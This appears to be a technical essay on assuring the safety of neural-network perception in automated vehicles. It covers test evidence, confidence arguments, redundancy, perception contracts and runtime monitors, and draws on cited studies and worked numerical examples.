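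Data coverage shows which conditions the tests include. A test set with examples of 57 out of 60 combinations of conditions covers 95 per cent, but the three missing combinations may be the most dangerous. Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed, so a set can cover every kind of weather and still contain no car with a roof box.

Simulation supplies scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage, but the simulated images must cause the same errors as real ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared simulated tests with two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, in which a person partly blocked the view. Detection failed in the faster drive, and some simulated cases showed a similar delay. The paper presents this as confirmation that its simulation reflects reality, but two drives are weak evidence for a claim that general.

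In silent operation, or shadow mode, the network runs in a vehicle that a person drives, and its output does not affect the vehicle. A million customer cars that each cover 10,000 km a year would drive the 30 billion km in three years. The software can often use later frames to determine what was on the road. Once the stationary car is 30 m away, it is easy to identify, and the software can check whether the network reported it in time. Silent operation also avoids a problem with active systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem: if a system has braked, its log contains no direct record of what would have happened without braking, so assessors have to reconstruct this with a model.

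No carmaker can store every recording, so the software has to select which scenes to save. If it saves only scenes in which the network detected a car, it discards every complete miss. To capture those misses, it needs a separate trigger, such as hard braking by the driver or a radar echo with no matching entry on the object list.

Burton also includes checks that catch errors during the drive. Their diagnostic coverage is the share of a given kind of error that they detect. If the network misses one car in 1,000 and a comparison with radar data catches 90 per cent of those misses, the system still misses one car in 10,000. Some false negatives may have no effective check, whereas filters can remove many false positives, so developers may prefer a network with more false positives and fewer false negatives.

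### The confidence argument

A high pass rate is convincing only if the tests could have exposed the faults that matter. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) proposes a separate confidence argument to show this, which has to support four claims about the test evidence. The table applies these claims to ordinary dataset tests and to one method that searches for small, harmful changes to an image.

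| Claim | Tests on a dataset | Search for harmful small changes |
|---|---|---|
| The samples can reveal the relevant faults | They give an overall figure but may hide a systematic weakness | It finds only faults that such changes trigger |
| The samples represent the real inputs | They probably share the biases of the training data | The result depends on the images chosen as starting points |
| The measurement is related to performance on the road | Yes, if the test camera and software match those in the vehicle | Unclear |
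| The result extends to untested inputs | Only as far as the size and make-up of the dataset allow | Unclear |

An experiment on pedestrian recognition illustrates the first claim. Burton and colleagues trained a compact network, SqueezeNet, on CityPersons, a public set of street images. They looked for feature maps (grids of intermediate values inside the network) that responded to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. They counted a feature map as active if its average value was higher over the lower body than over the whole image.

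Across ten feature maps, activation was 80 to 85 per cent in the original images and 5 to 25 per cent in the masked ones. The network had learned features specific to legs, which a count of false negatives would not have revealed. A test set in which nearly everyone's legs are visible could therefore overstate how well the network recognises a person standing behind a broken-down car.

The experiment does not show how large that effect is. Burton and colleagues chose these feature maps because the maps responded to legs, so a drop was expected. They did not report how many masked pedestrians the network then missed. The result supports adding tests with hidden legs, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

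### Evidence before release

The main objection to a probabilistic contract is that nobody can show such low failure rates before release. This is true if road tests are the only evidence, because showing that a system meets one bound would take 300 years of test driving. Updates strengthen the objection, because a retrained network is a new component and its count of failure-free encounters starts again unless the developers can justify carrying over the old evidence.

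Evidence from development can reduce the number of encounters. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what assessors already believe about the software. The assessors state only what they can justify, for example that they are 90 per cent confident that the software meets a very strict target. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any distribution of belief consistent with that statement would give after the tests.

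Their formula has a simple approximation for a run without failures. If the strict target is far below one failure in a million encounters, assessors who start out 90 per cent confident that the system meets it need about 750,000 failure-free encounters to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. If they start out 50 per cent confident, they need about 2.9 million, almost as many as with no prior evidence. Most of the reduction in encounters therefore comes from a judgement about the development process, and that judgement needs its own evidence.

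A single failure can undo much of the confidence gained from failure-free operation. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes, so it can produce false positives and false negatives. In their illustrative scenario, the monitor makes an error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the assessors know which kind of error it was, and can justify a tiny minimum probability for each kind, the monitor needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to restore 95 per cent confidence. This is about a thousand times more than the number calculated when the kind of error is ignored. Without the minimum probabilities, no number of correct decisions is enough. A log for the example contract should therefore record false negatives and false positives separately.

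Their most troubling result is that when assessors have some doubt that successive outcomes are independent, worst-case confidence first rises with the number of failure-free decisions but eventually falls towards zero. Unreliable software that has so far met only easy conditions would probably also have a very long clean record. A test fleet that drives the same dry motorway all summer has this problem, and more kilometres there will not help. These are worst cases with invented targets, so they do not predict how any real system will perform.

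A carmaker can also release the system in stages, starting with a small fleet and enlarging it somewhat after each period without failures. With 1,000 customer cars that each cover 10,000 km a year, and the encounter rate assumed above, the first year yields 1,000 encounters. If the system handles all of them without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate per encounter is 0.3 per cent. Staged release limits the number of people exposed while the evidence is weak, but the early customers still bear a risk that nobody has yet bounded tightly.

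### Redundancy in a freight train study

Engineers can also accept a higher failure rate from each component. Suppose the vehicle has three independent ways to detect a stationary car, and each misses one in a hundred. All three miss the same car once in a million encounters. Showing that each has a miss rate of at most 1 per cent takes about 300 encounters without a miss, while showing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about three million. Fränzle's *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?* similarly describes traditional safety mechanisms as a bridge between the performance of perception and the safety of the whole driving function.

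In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues worked this out for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. They assumed that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, and that obstacles or degraded images occur twice in 24 hours.

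| Design | Calculation | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 2/24 × 0.04² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two independent modules | 2/24 × (0.04²)² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three independent modules | 2/24 × (0.04²)³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Target | | 10⁻⁷ |

Three modules beat the target by a factor of almost 300, even though each channel alone falls far short of it. The design brakes the train whenever the modules disagree, so a false alarm in one channel can cause unnecessary braking. If each of the six channels independently raised a false alarm in 2 per cent of images, at least one would do so in 11 per cent of images. A train can stop for a false alarm more safely than a car on a busy motorway can.

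The 4 per cent is an assumption, so Peleska and colleagues also designed a test to measure the error rate of a trained network. They divide the possible images into classes that the network processes in an equivalent way. Testers then draw random labelled images in batches, each large enough to include every known class. From the share of false negatives in each batch, they calculate an upper confidence limit:

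UCL = p̄ + t × s / √w

Here p̄ is the average share of false negatives, s is how much that share varies between batches, w is the number of batches, and t is a factor from a standard statistical table that depends on w and the chosen confidence level.

The batch size follows from the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to collect at least one of every coupon. In an example with invented inputs, ten types of obstacle, alone or in pairs, lead to 165 classes of false negatives and 165 of false positives. About 0.012 per cent of images fall into each class. Testers would then need about 53,000 random images on average to see all 330 classes at least once, and a reliable batch would have to be larger.

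The method makes it less likely that testers overlook a whole class of errors. It still needs independent images in realistic proportions, and no public dataset of railway obstacles existed. Peleska and colleagues tested the division into classes on images of handwritten digits. Their study therefore offers a test design and a calculation of what redundancy could achieve, but no measured failure rate for obstacle detection.

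### Common causes

The low rate for three modules assumes that misses are independent. If 1 per cent of each channel's misses instead have a cause that affects all six channels at once, all six miss 0.04 per cent of obstacles together. This gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ missed obstacles per hour, about 330 times the target and 100,000 times the rate calculated for independent modules. Adding a fourth module would hardly change this higher rate.

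To meet the target, shared misses must occur in no more than about 1.2 of every million encounters. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 2.5 million encounters to show this directly. Redundancy makes each channel much easier to test, but testers must then show that the channels do not fail together, which takes most of the effort that redundancy saved.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras. They expect at least one channel to recognise such images, for example because consecutive frames show no distinct shapes, and to stop the train. This is plausible for dense fog, but in light haze the image still contains shapes, and both channels may miss a grey obstacle without raising an alarm.

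Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for other shared causes. They identify the pixels essential to each channel's answer, check whether the two sets are independent, and if so conclude that the misses are independent too. That conclusion is doubtful, because two channels can rely on different parts of a car and both fail when the whole car has low contrast. Directly comparing which obstacles each channel misses would be better evidence, though it needs many more images.

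Peleska and colleagues point out that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Errors due to imperfect training are systematic, so certifying the design would require additional standards, including ISO 21448.

Running different kinds of sensors in parallel, as Burton proposes, removes some common causes of failure, since a low sun that blinds a camera does not blind a radar. But software can reintroduce a common cause if developers train the camera and lidar networks on recordings of the same drives. Both networks may then fail to recognise an object missing from those recordings, such as an overturned caravan.

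The rest of the vehicle can compensate for some perception failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) modelled how perception and the driving policy, which chooses the vehicle's actions, contribute to accidents. Some of its experiments assumed that the policy failed at a rate of 0.001 after a perception failure and at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ after a correct and timely detection. The policy's own failures dominated the risk because perception rarely failed. With the 10⁻⁶ rate, perception failures would dominate if they occurred in more than one case in a thousand. At 130 km/h, with nobody watching the road, failing to detect a stationary car would lead to a crash far more often than the assumed once in a thousand times.

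## Deriving the guarantee from what the vehicle controller needs

The example contract limits the error in the reported distance to 5 m throughout the approach, although the vehicle needs that accuracy only around the point where it has to start braking. Engineers can instead work out how large the perception error can be in each situation before the controller makes the vehicle unsafe, and use that bound as the guarantee. Nautilus, a science magazine, gives the example of a driver who knows that the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph and can therefore avoid speeding by staying 5 mph below the speed limit. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, an early version of this approach, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built approximations of perception models from data, the safety requirements for the whole system and an analysis of the downstream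 software.

### The permitted error at each speed

Suppose a simple controller brakes fully whenever perception reports a stationary car at 150 m or less, with the same delay and deceleration as in the example contract. At 130 km/h the vehicle needs 145 m to stop, so the reported distance must be 150 m or less by the time the true distance is 145 m (ignoring the 1.2 m between frames), and must stay within that limit afterwards. Before that point, any output is safe, even an empty list. At a true distance of 100 m, an overestimate of 50 m does no harm, because the controller still brakes fully.

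At lower speeds the vehicle can start braking later, so perception may be further off:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Permitted overestimate at the last moment to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 145 m | 5 m |
| 120 km/h | 126 m | 24 m |
| 110 km/h | 108 m | 42 m |
| 60 km/h | 40 m | 110 m |

If the camera points a tenth of a degree too far down, the reported distance falls to 150 m only when the car is actually 125 m away. Braking from 130 km/h, the vehicle hits the car at about 56 km/h, but from 119 km/h it can still stop. A carmaker can therefore accept a less accurate camera if it lowers the vehicle's top speed.

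The result depends on the definition of safety. This calculation considers only collisions with the car ahead, so it permits perception to report a car on an empty road. To rule that out, engineers have to add the risk of being hit from behind to the definition.

### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. In the example, the state consists of the distance and the speed. The definition in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses an invariant set R. This is a set of safe states that the vehicle need never leave, such as all combinations of distance and speed from which it can still stop. M has to meet two conditions:

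- **Conformance:** h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x in R and every environment e in E
- **Correctness:** f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every state x in R and every output y in M(x)

Here h is the perception function including the camera, e stands for conditions such as fog or light, g is the controller, and f gives the vehicle's next state. Conformance means that the contract covers everything the real network outputs. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted output the controller receives. If both hold and the vehicle starts in R, every later state is in R too. In a safety contract, E contains the assumptions and M is the guarantee.

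Making one condition easier to meet makes the other harder. Any network satisfies a contract that permits every output, but the vehicle will crash under it. Permitting only the exact truth keeps the vehicle safe, but no real network meets that requirement.

Engineers can check correctness mathematically because they can write the controller and the vehicle's motion as equations. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this by searching for the worst sequence of perception errors and disturbances over a fixed period. Nobody can prove conformance in the same way, because no equation describes every image that a camera might record on a road.

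### Learning a contract from 24,144 images

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, wrote a program that finds perception contracts automatically. They tested it on a simulated electric vehicle that follows its lane at about 10 km/h. Its perception software, built around a network called LaneNet, estimates the vehicle's distance d from the centre of the lane and its heading ψ relative to the lane. The program works as follows:

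1. It starts from a controller that is provably safe when it receives the true values. The proof relies on an invariant, which requires that V = √(d² + ψ²), a measure of how far the vehicle is from driving straight along the centre, never grows from one step to the next.
2. It takes 24,144 simulated images, from roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn, and pairs the network's estimate for each image with the true values. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities, labels each pair as safe or unsafe. A pair is safe if the controller would preserve the invariant when it acts on the estimate.
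3. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the true and estimated values, that separates the safe pairs from the unsafe ones without a single error. This tree is the proposed contract.
4. The solver searches everything the tree permits, including pairs that never occurred in the images, for an estimate that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds it to the unsafe pairs and builds a new tree. Otherwise the contract is finished.

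The strict invariant ruled out harmless errors near the centre of the lane. If the vehicle is 1 cm to the right of the centre line and the network places it 1 cm to the left, the controller steers further right and V grows. Astorga and colleagues therefore allowed V to grow as long as it stays below 1, which keeps the vehicle within about 1 m of the centre of a lane 4 m wide. They had divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions. Images with unsafe estimates appeared in 18 regions under the strict invariant and in ten under the relaxed one.

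At a constant speed, the program found contracts for up to 38 of the 40 regions. When the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, it found contracts for all 40. On images from 800 further simulated drives, the constant-speed contracts classified 99.9 per cent of estimates correctly in regions where all the training images were safe. In the other regions, where perception is more likely to be dangerous, they classified only 80 to 89 per cent correctly, depending on which values the tree could use.

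One of these contracts applies when the vehicle is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and points back towards it by 6 to 9 degrees. If the position error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the contract allows a heading error of up to 7.6 degrees in the direction that makes the controller steer away from the centre, and sets no limit in the other direction. Different limits apply to larger combined errors. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

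A contract can also expose errors that happen to do no harm. In one image of a three-lane road, the network recognised only two lanes, so the controller held its heading when it should have steered right. The vehicle still satisfied the invariant at low speed, but would have violated it at a higher speed. The estimate was unsafe under the contract in both cases, because the contract has to hold at every speed the model covers.

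The proof of correctness has a gap. Rounding and approximated trigonometry sometimes caused the solver to return counterexamples that the contract already excluded. If the solver found only such false counterexamples, the program accepted the contract, which Astorga and colleagues acknowledge is not a proof.

### Conditions on the output, without the network

Astorga and colleagues need a trained network before they can derive a contract, whereas Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues leave the network out of the analysis in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They study an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

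The network estimates the aircraft's distance and heading, each as one of three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. A machine with 99 states models the controller and the aircraft's motion. In this model the network may output any estimate at any time, however wrong. An algorithm finds and removes all the output sequences that could take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which excludes no more than safety requires.

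The result allows errors that do not change what the controller does. For example, when the aircraft is far to the right and points further right, three of the nine estimates are safe because the controller turns left in response to each of them, even though only one is correct. Developers can test any network against this result, which is more lenient than requiring the correct estimate.

This condition refers to the aircraft's true position, which is unavailable to the software while the aircraft is taxiing. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived another assumption that refers only to the network's outputs, so that a monitor can check it during operation. This assumption has seven states. With 303 possible estimates, it grows to 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

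With this monitor, the network's accuracy affects availability but not safety. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that the outputs would violate the assumption during a run, at which point the aircraft has to stop. This probability approached one as runs got longer for both networks they tested, but more slowly for the more accurate one.

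A monitor of this kind would not work for the example contract. The aircraft starts from a known position and moves predictably, so a sequence of estimates can be judged without knowing the true state. A stationary car can be anywhere on the motorway, so an empty object list can be right or wrong, and an analysis based only on the list would have to rule out every empty list. The version that refers to the true state is still useful, because testers know where the car is.

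### Contracts on a simulated highway

Goyal and colleagues wrote their contracts by hand and checked them in traffic. They divide the system into the environment and the automated car, and the car into perception and control. The top-level contract says that the car never runs into a vehicle in front of it. The lower contracts have to imply this:

- **Automated car:** it brakes whenever it is in danger, meaning that it is moving and the gap to the nearest vehicle in its lane is no more than its braking distance plus 1 m. The braking distance is v² / (2 × 4.6 m/s²).
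- **Perception:** the reported position of each vehicle is off by at most 2 m along the road, the lane is right, and a vehicle ahead never appears as one behind.
- **Control:** it subtracts 2 m from the reported gap and brakes if the remainder meets the same condition.
- **Environment:** among other things, a car that brakes while its gap still exceeds its braking distance stays safe, and no single step takes it from outside the danger zone to a gap too short for braking.

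Perception guarantees the 2 m bound, and control relies on it. If a vehicle is 40 m away and perception reports 42 m, control subtracts the 2 m, calculates with 40 m and brakes in time. Goyal and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of a model, to prove that the lower contracts imply the top one. They revised the contracts repeatedly, because a contract that is too weak fails this proof and one that is too strong fails in simulation.

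The simulation used CARLA, an open driving simulator, and InterFuser, an existing learned driving system. The automated car drove in the middle of three lanes while two other vehicles moved around it. The model checker generated 144 traffic situations, and each was run in two kinds of weather. The table gives the number of runs in which each contract failed. The last column counts only failures in the period of continuous danger leading up to a crash.

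| Contract | Failed at any time (288 runs) | Failed just before a crash (62 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 62 | 62 |
| Car brakes when in danger | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |
| Environment: no jump from outside the danger zone to too short a gap | 146 | 0 |

In 57 crashes the car failed to brake although it was in danger. Both perception and control violated their contracts in 51 of these, perception alone in five and control alone in one. In two more crashes perception violated its contract but the car braked. The remaining three exposed a mistake in the definition of a crash, because another vehicle had hit the car and dragged it along.

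Goyal and colleagues then split control into a planner, which estimates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision step, which applies the brakes. Of the 52 crashes with a control failure, both parts failed in 41, only the planner in eight and only the decision step in three. The planner tended to fail when another vehicle was partly in the car's lane. When the decision step failed, the car did not brake even though the planner had detected the danger.

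These counts show which component broke its contract, but not that the failure caused the crash. Braking during the final stretch could have prevented only one of the 62 crashes. In the other 61, the gap was already too short when the danger began. One reason is that other vehicles cut in, and another is probably the perception module's range of 20 m. At 4.6 m/s², a car needs more than 20 m to brake from any speed above about 49 km/h, so a stationary obstacle would come into range too late. The study is good evidence that contracts help to locate faults, but it provides little evidence about driving at 130 km/h, where the example contract needs a range of 150 m.

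### Calculating the safe lighting conditions

The contracts described so far take the environment as given. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) calculate which environmental conditions are safe. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far a system is from its desired path. If this measure keeps falling until the system is close to the path, the system is stable. A Lyapunov perception contract permits only perception outputs under which the measure falls.

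The algorithm starts with a wide range of conditions and samples images from it. It uses the network's outputs to fit a typical estimate for each state and a radius around that estimate that contains a chosen share of the outputs. It then checks whether the Lyapunov function decreases for every output within the radius. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range towards a normal case, such as full light with no snow, and repeats the process. Narrower conditions usually mean smaller errors, so the check eventually succeeds if the system is stable in the normal case.

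Li and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must come within 3.6 m of its planned path. They varied brightness and the angle of the sun in simulated images, and brightness and snow in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. For both sets, the algorithm found conditions under which the landing is stable. These were irregular combinations of the two factors, which separate limits for each factor cannot describe exactly. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, also searched for conditions that break the requirement and found that a low sun can do so.

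This would help with the example contract, whose limit of 1,000 lux is only illustrative. With a suitable simulator, engineers could calculate the combinations of brightness and sun angle at which the vehicle still stops in time. But the method needs conditions that a few numbers can describe, and a dirty windscreen or an unusual load on the car ahead is hard to describe that way.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

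The true state is unknown during a drive, so the software can't check directly whether an output is in M(x). It can instead work out which true states are compatible with the output. *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) does this for a small drone, using a contract that returns a set containing the true value with high probability.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses such a set to correct the input to the controller. If perception reports a car at 160 m, and the true distance could be anything from 140 to 165 m, the controller uses 140 m. The method estimates the set with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions, so repeated queries give a range of answers. The training data were 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving.

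The test combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios in which the automated car follows another vehicle. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, the nine in clear weather were safe, but the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 per cent on average.

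In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the estimated set at some point. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The correction's success also depended on the controller. With the same networks and weather, it made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, but only six with another.

The correction helps much less when the network misses a car completely. An empty list is consistent with an empty road or a car beyond the guaranteed range, and neither requires the controller to brake. If the network breaks its guarantee by missing a car at 100 m, the estimated set doesn't include that car either.

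### Coverage, tight bounds and traffic

Perception contracts replace the question "is the output right?" with a better one, but the answer still depends on data. The landing studies make this explicit. To know the share of outputs within the contract to within a tolerance ε, with a probability of error δ, their method draws

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

samples. For a tolerance of one percentage point and a 5 per cent probability of error, that is about 15,000 images. The result applies only to conditions in the proportions in which the engineers sampled them. Even 95 per cent conformance would leave about six of the 125 frames in an approach outside the contract, and the safety proof does not cover any of those frames. The contracts of Astorga and colleagues also judge each image separately, and they leave sequences of frames to future work.

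A bound can also be too tight for any available network to meet. At 130 km/h, the simple controller tolerates an overestimate of only 5 m at the critical moment, which is less than the error a slightly tilted camera causes. Engineers can see this from the calculation while they can still lower the speed, add a radar or change the controller. A fixed bound is also unlikely to hold for inputs unlike the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) addresses this with a controller that measures its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs and becomes more cautious as that uncertainty grows.

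Traffic is the hardest problem because the state on a highway includes every nearby vehicle and what its driver may do next. In lane keeping, two numbers describe most of what matters, and the lane does not react. Goyal and colleagues object that automatically derived contracts ignore moving surroundings such as other vehicles and scale badly to systems with several networks. Their own handwritten contracts avoid the scaling problem, but other vehicles broke the assumption about sudden jumps in about half of the runs.

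The stationary car in the example contract is the easiest case. If the car ahead is moving, the permitted error depends on how hard it might brake, so engineers have to assume a maximum deceleration. If they assume 8 m/s² and the car ahead runs into a lorry and stops almost at once, the automated vehicle can still hit that car even if perception reports its position within the permitted error in every frame.

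## Detecting a broken assumption while driving

A perception contract bounds perception error only under the conditions for which engineers derived it. If fog forms or a knock tilts the camera, the proof about the controller is still correct but no longer applies to the drive. An operation-time monitor must detect the change early enough for the vehicle to end automated driving safely.

### What a monitor can measure

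While the vehicle drives, software can measure how sharp a camera frame is, how many of its pixels are fully white and how old it is, and compare each value with a limit in the contract. The object list is harder to check. To judge whether an empty list is correct, the monitor would need the information that the network is there to provide. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes this as the oracle problem. The truth becomes available only later, when someone labels the recordings.

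Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of error. *Run-time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) identifies three approaches in earlier research: comparing the current situation with past failures, checking the output for contradictions, and using the network's own uncertainty. Such signs can lead to both false alarms and missed errors. At dusk, the light may fall below the example contract's 1,000 lux, and a monitor of the assumptions would raise an alarm even if the network still detected every car. The same monitor would raise no alarm if the network missed a car on a bright day while every assumption held.

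| Monitor | Input | Method | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and sensor checks | Camera frames, time stamps | Compare blur, contrast and delay with limits | Which limit the image exceeds | A sharp image of an unfamiliar object passes |
| ODD checks | Map position, speed, light and rain sensors | Compare with the permitted conditions | Inside or outside the ODD | The network can also fail inside the ODD |
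| Out-of-distribution detection | Camera frames or values inside the network | Compare with the training data | Score for how unfamiliar the input is | Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, familiar ones can cause errors |
| Plausibility checks | Object lists from other sensors or earlier frames | Look for contradictions | Consistent or inconsistent | An error common to both lists passes |

These monitors work at different layers of the vehicle. ODD checks, on which Burton and Hawkins's strategy depends, apply to the whole vehicle, and the other three kinds apply mostly to the perception function. The timers and memory checks from the computer's contract work at a lower layer.

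### Image and sensor checks

Image checks are the most direct way to monitor the camera assumptions. The software might count fully white pixels to detect glare, and measure how abruptly brightness changes at edges to detect blur. Sharpness is hard to judge from an arbitrary scene, though, because an empty grey road has few edges even when the focus is perfect. Lane markings are a better reference because their edges are sharp in reality.

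The check also has to work on small parts of the frame, because a drop just large enough to hide the distant car covers only about 0.016 per cent of the pixels.

Ferreira and colleagues report that conventional image processing can find water drops, and that another method checks the camera's alignment against a motion sensor. Such methods are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and they don't depend on how the network works. But they can't detect that the scene contains a kind of object the network never learned, so an overturned caravan in good light would pass every image check.

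Regulators are also concerned with whether systems can detect reduced visibility. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a camera-based Level 2 system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and was intended partly to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. This ability matters more in a Level 3 system, because the driver may not be watching the road when the camera images degrade.

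### ODD checks

An ODD check compares the vehicle's surroundings with a list of permitted conditions. A digital map shows whether the road is a motorway, and sensors measure speed, light and rain. The result is easy to explain to a driver or an accident investigator, which is an advantage over most other monitors.

Some conditions are hard to measure in time. A fog sensor on the vehicle measures the air around it, but the contract concerns the air between the vehicle and a car 150 m ahead. At 130 km/h, the vehicle reaches a fog bank at that distance in about four seconds.

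Checking external conditions is enough only if the network makes practically no errors within them. Otherwise, Ferreira and colleagues recommend monitors tailored to the particular network. Salvi and colleagues took a step toward this by turning their groups of driving images into a monitor that raises an alarm in conditions where one particular detector tends to fail. The method marked two of the ten groups as unreliable. One was a clear night on a city street with a dark, low-contrast image. The other was an overcast day on a city street, which few people would have listed as a difficult condition.

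### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs that differ from the training data, without relying on a list of conditions. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs it. Because developers train the autoencoder on ordinary driving images, it reconstructs those well and unusual ones badly. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds a threshold. A weakness is that the autoencoder and the perception network may learn different features from the same images, so an image that is easy for one can be hard for the other.

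Other methods monitor the perception network's internal activity. During training, developers record which of its neurons respond to each image. During the drive, the monitor checks for patterns that never occurred in training. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer of a network to monitor, and results vary between datasets.

A third approach, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image, each time with random parts switched off. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. The drawback is the computing time. At the illustrative 60 ms per frame from the computer's contract, ten runs in succession would take 600 ms, while the contract requires a result within 100 ms.

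A deeper problem with all these methods is that the network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. It may easily detect a car with an unusual roof box that is unlike anything in the training data, yet miss a dark car against a low sun even though the scene resembles many training images. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to test monitors on whether they catch the network's errors, rather than whether they recognise unusual images.

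### Plausibility checks

Plausibility checks look for contradictions between outputs that should agree. A car should not appear, vanish and reappear in successive frames, and the camera should also detect an object that the lidar detects 100 m ahead. Of the four, only these checks can point directly to a missed car.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built such a monitor for a camera and a lidar. It works in four steps:

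1. It calculates a zone around the vehicle that depends on speed, steering and braking ability, and ignores objects outside this zone.
2. It discards entries that are too old, because the two sensors deliver data at different rates.
3. It compares the class, distance, width and height of each object on one list with those on the other.
4. It reports an inconsistency if an object has no match within set tolerances.

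If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that they are consistent. This is reasonable on an empty road, but it means the monitor raises no alarm when both sensors miss a stationary car.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three laboratory scenes. The monitor correctly ignored a dummy outside the zone, reported an inconsistency when only the lidar detected a dummy inside the zone, and accepted a traffic light that both sensors detected. No scene included an object inside the zone that both sensors missed. Both lists also came from the same type of detection network, which makes shared errors more likely. The test shows that the logic works, but it does not measure how often the monitor misses errors or raises false alarms.

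Comparison with earlier frames has a similar gap. A tracker can flag a car that the network reported and then lost, but not one that the network never reported. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that reduces this gap with two cameras. When a detector finds an object in only one of the two views, the software treats its absence from the other as a possible miss. However, fog or low sun can affect both cameras behind the same windscreen, so the detector may miss the object in both views.

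### How much risk remains

The benefit of a monitor depends on how often the assumptions fail, how often the monitor misses this and how dangerous the network then is. Let A mean that the assumptions hold during an approach to a stationary car, and G that the network keeps its guarantee. The probability of an unhandled perception failure is then bounded by:

P(fail) ≤ P(¬G | A) · P(A) + P(¬G | ¬A) · P(¬A and undetected)

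The first term covers failures while the assumptions hold, and the second covers failures after a break that the monitor missed. Suppose, for illustration, that the network fails in one approach in a million while the assumptions hold. The assumptions are broken in 0.1 per cent of approaches, the monitor misses 1 per cent of these breaks, and the network fails in 10 per cent of approaches with broken assumptions. Then:

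- First term: 10⁻⁶ × 0.999 ≈ 10⁻⁶
- Second term: 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

The two terms are about equal, so the total is about two failures in a million approaches. Changing one value at a time shows what each contributes:

| Case | Failures per million, assumptions hold | Failures per million, undetected break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Network ten times better while the assumptions hold | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
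| Monitor misses 0.1% of breaks instead of 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| No monitor | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Network fails in half of the undetected breaks | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The total is about fifty times higher without a monitor, even though the assumptions hold 99.9 per cent of the time. With the monitor in place, developers gain little from improving only the network or only the monitor.

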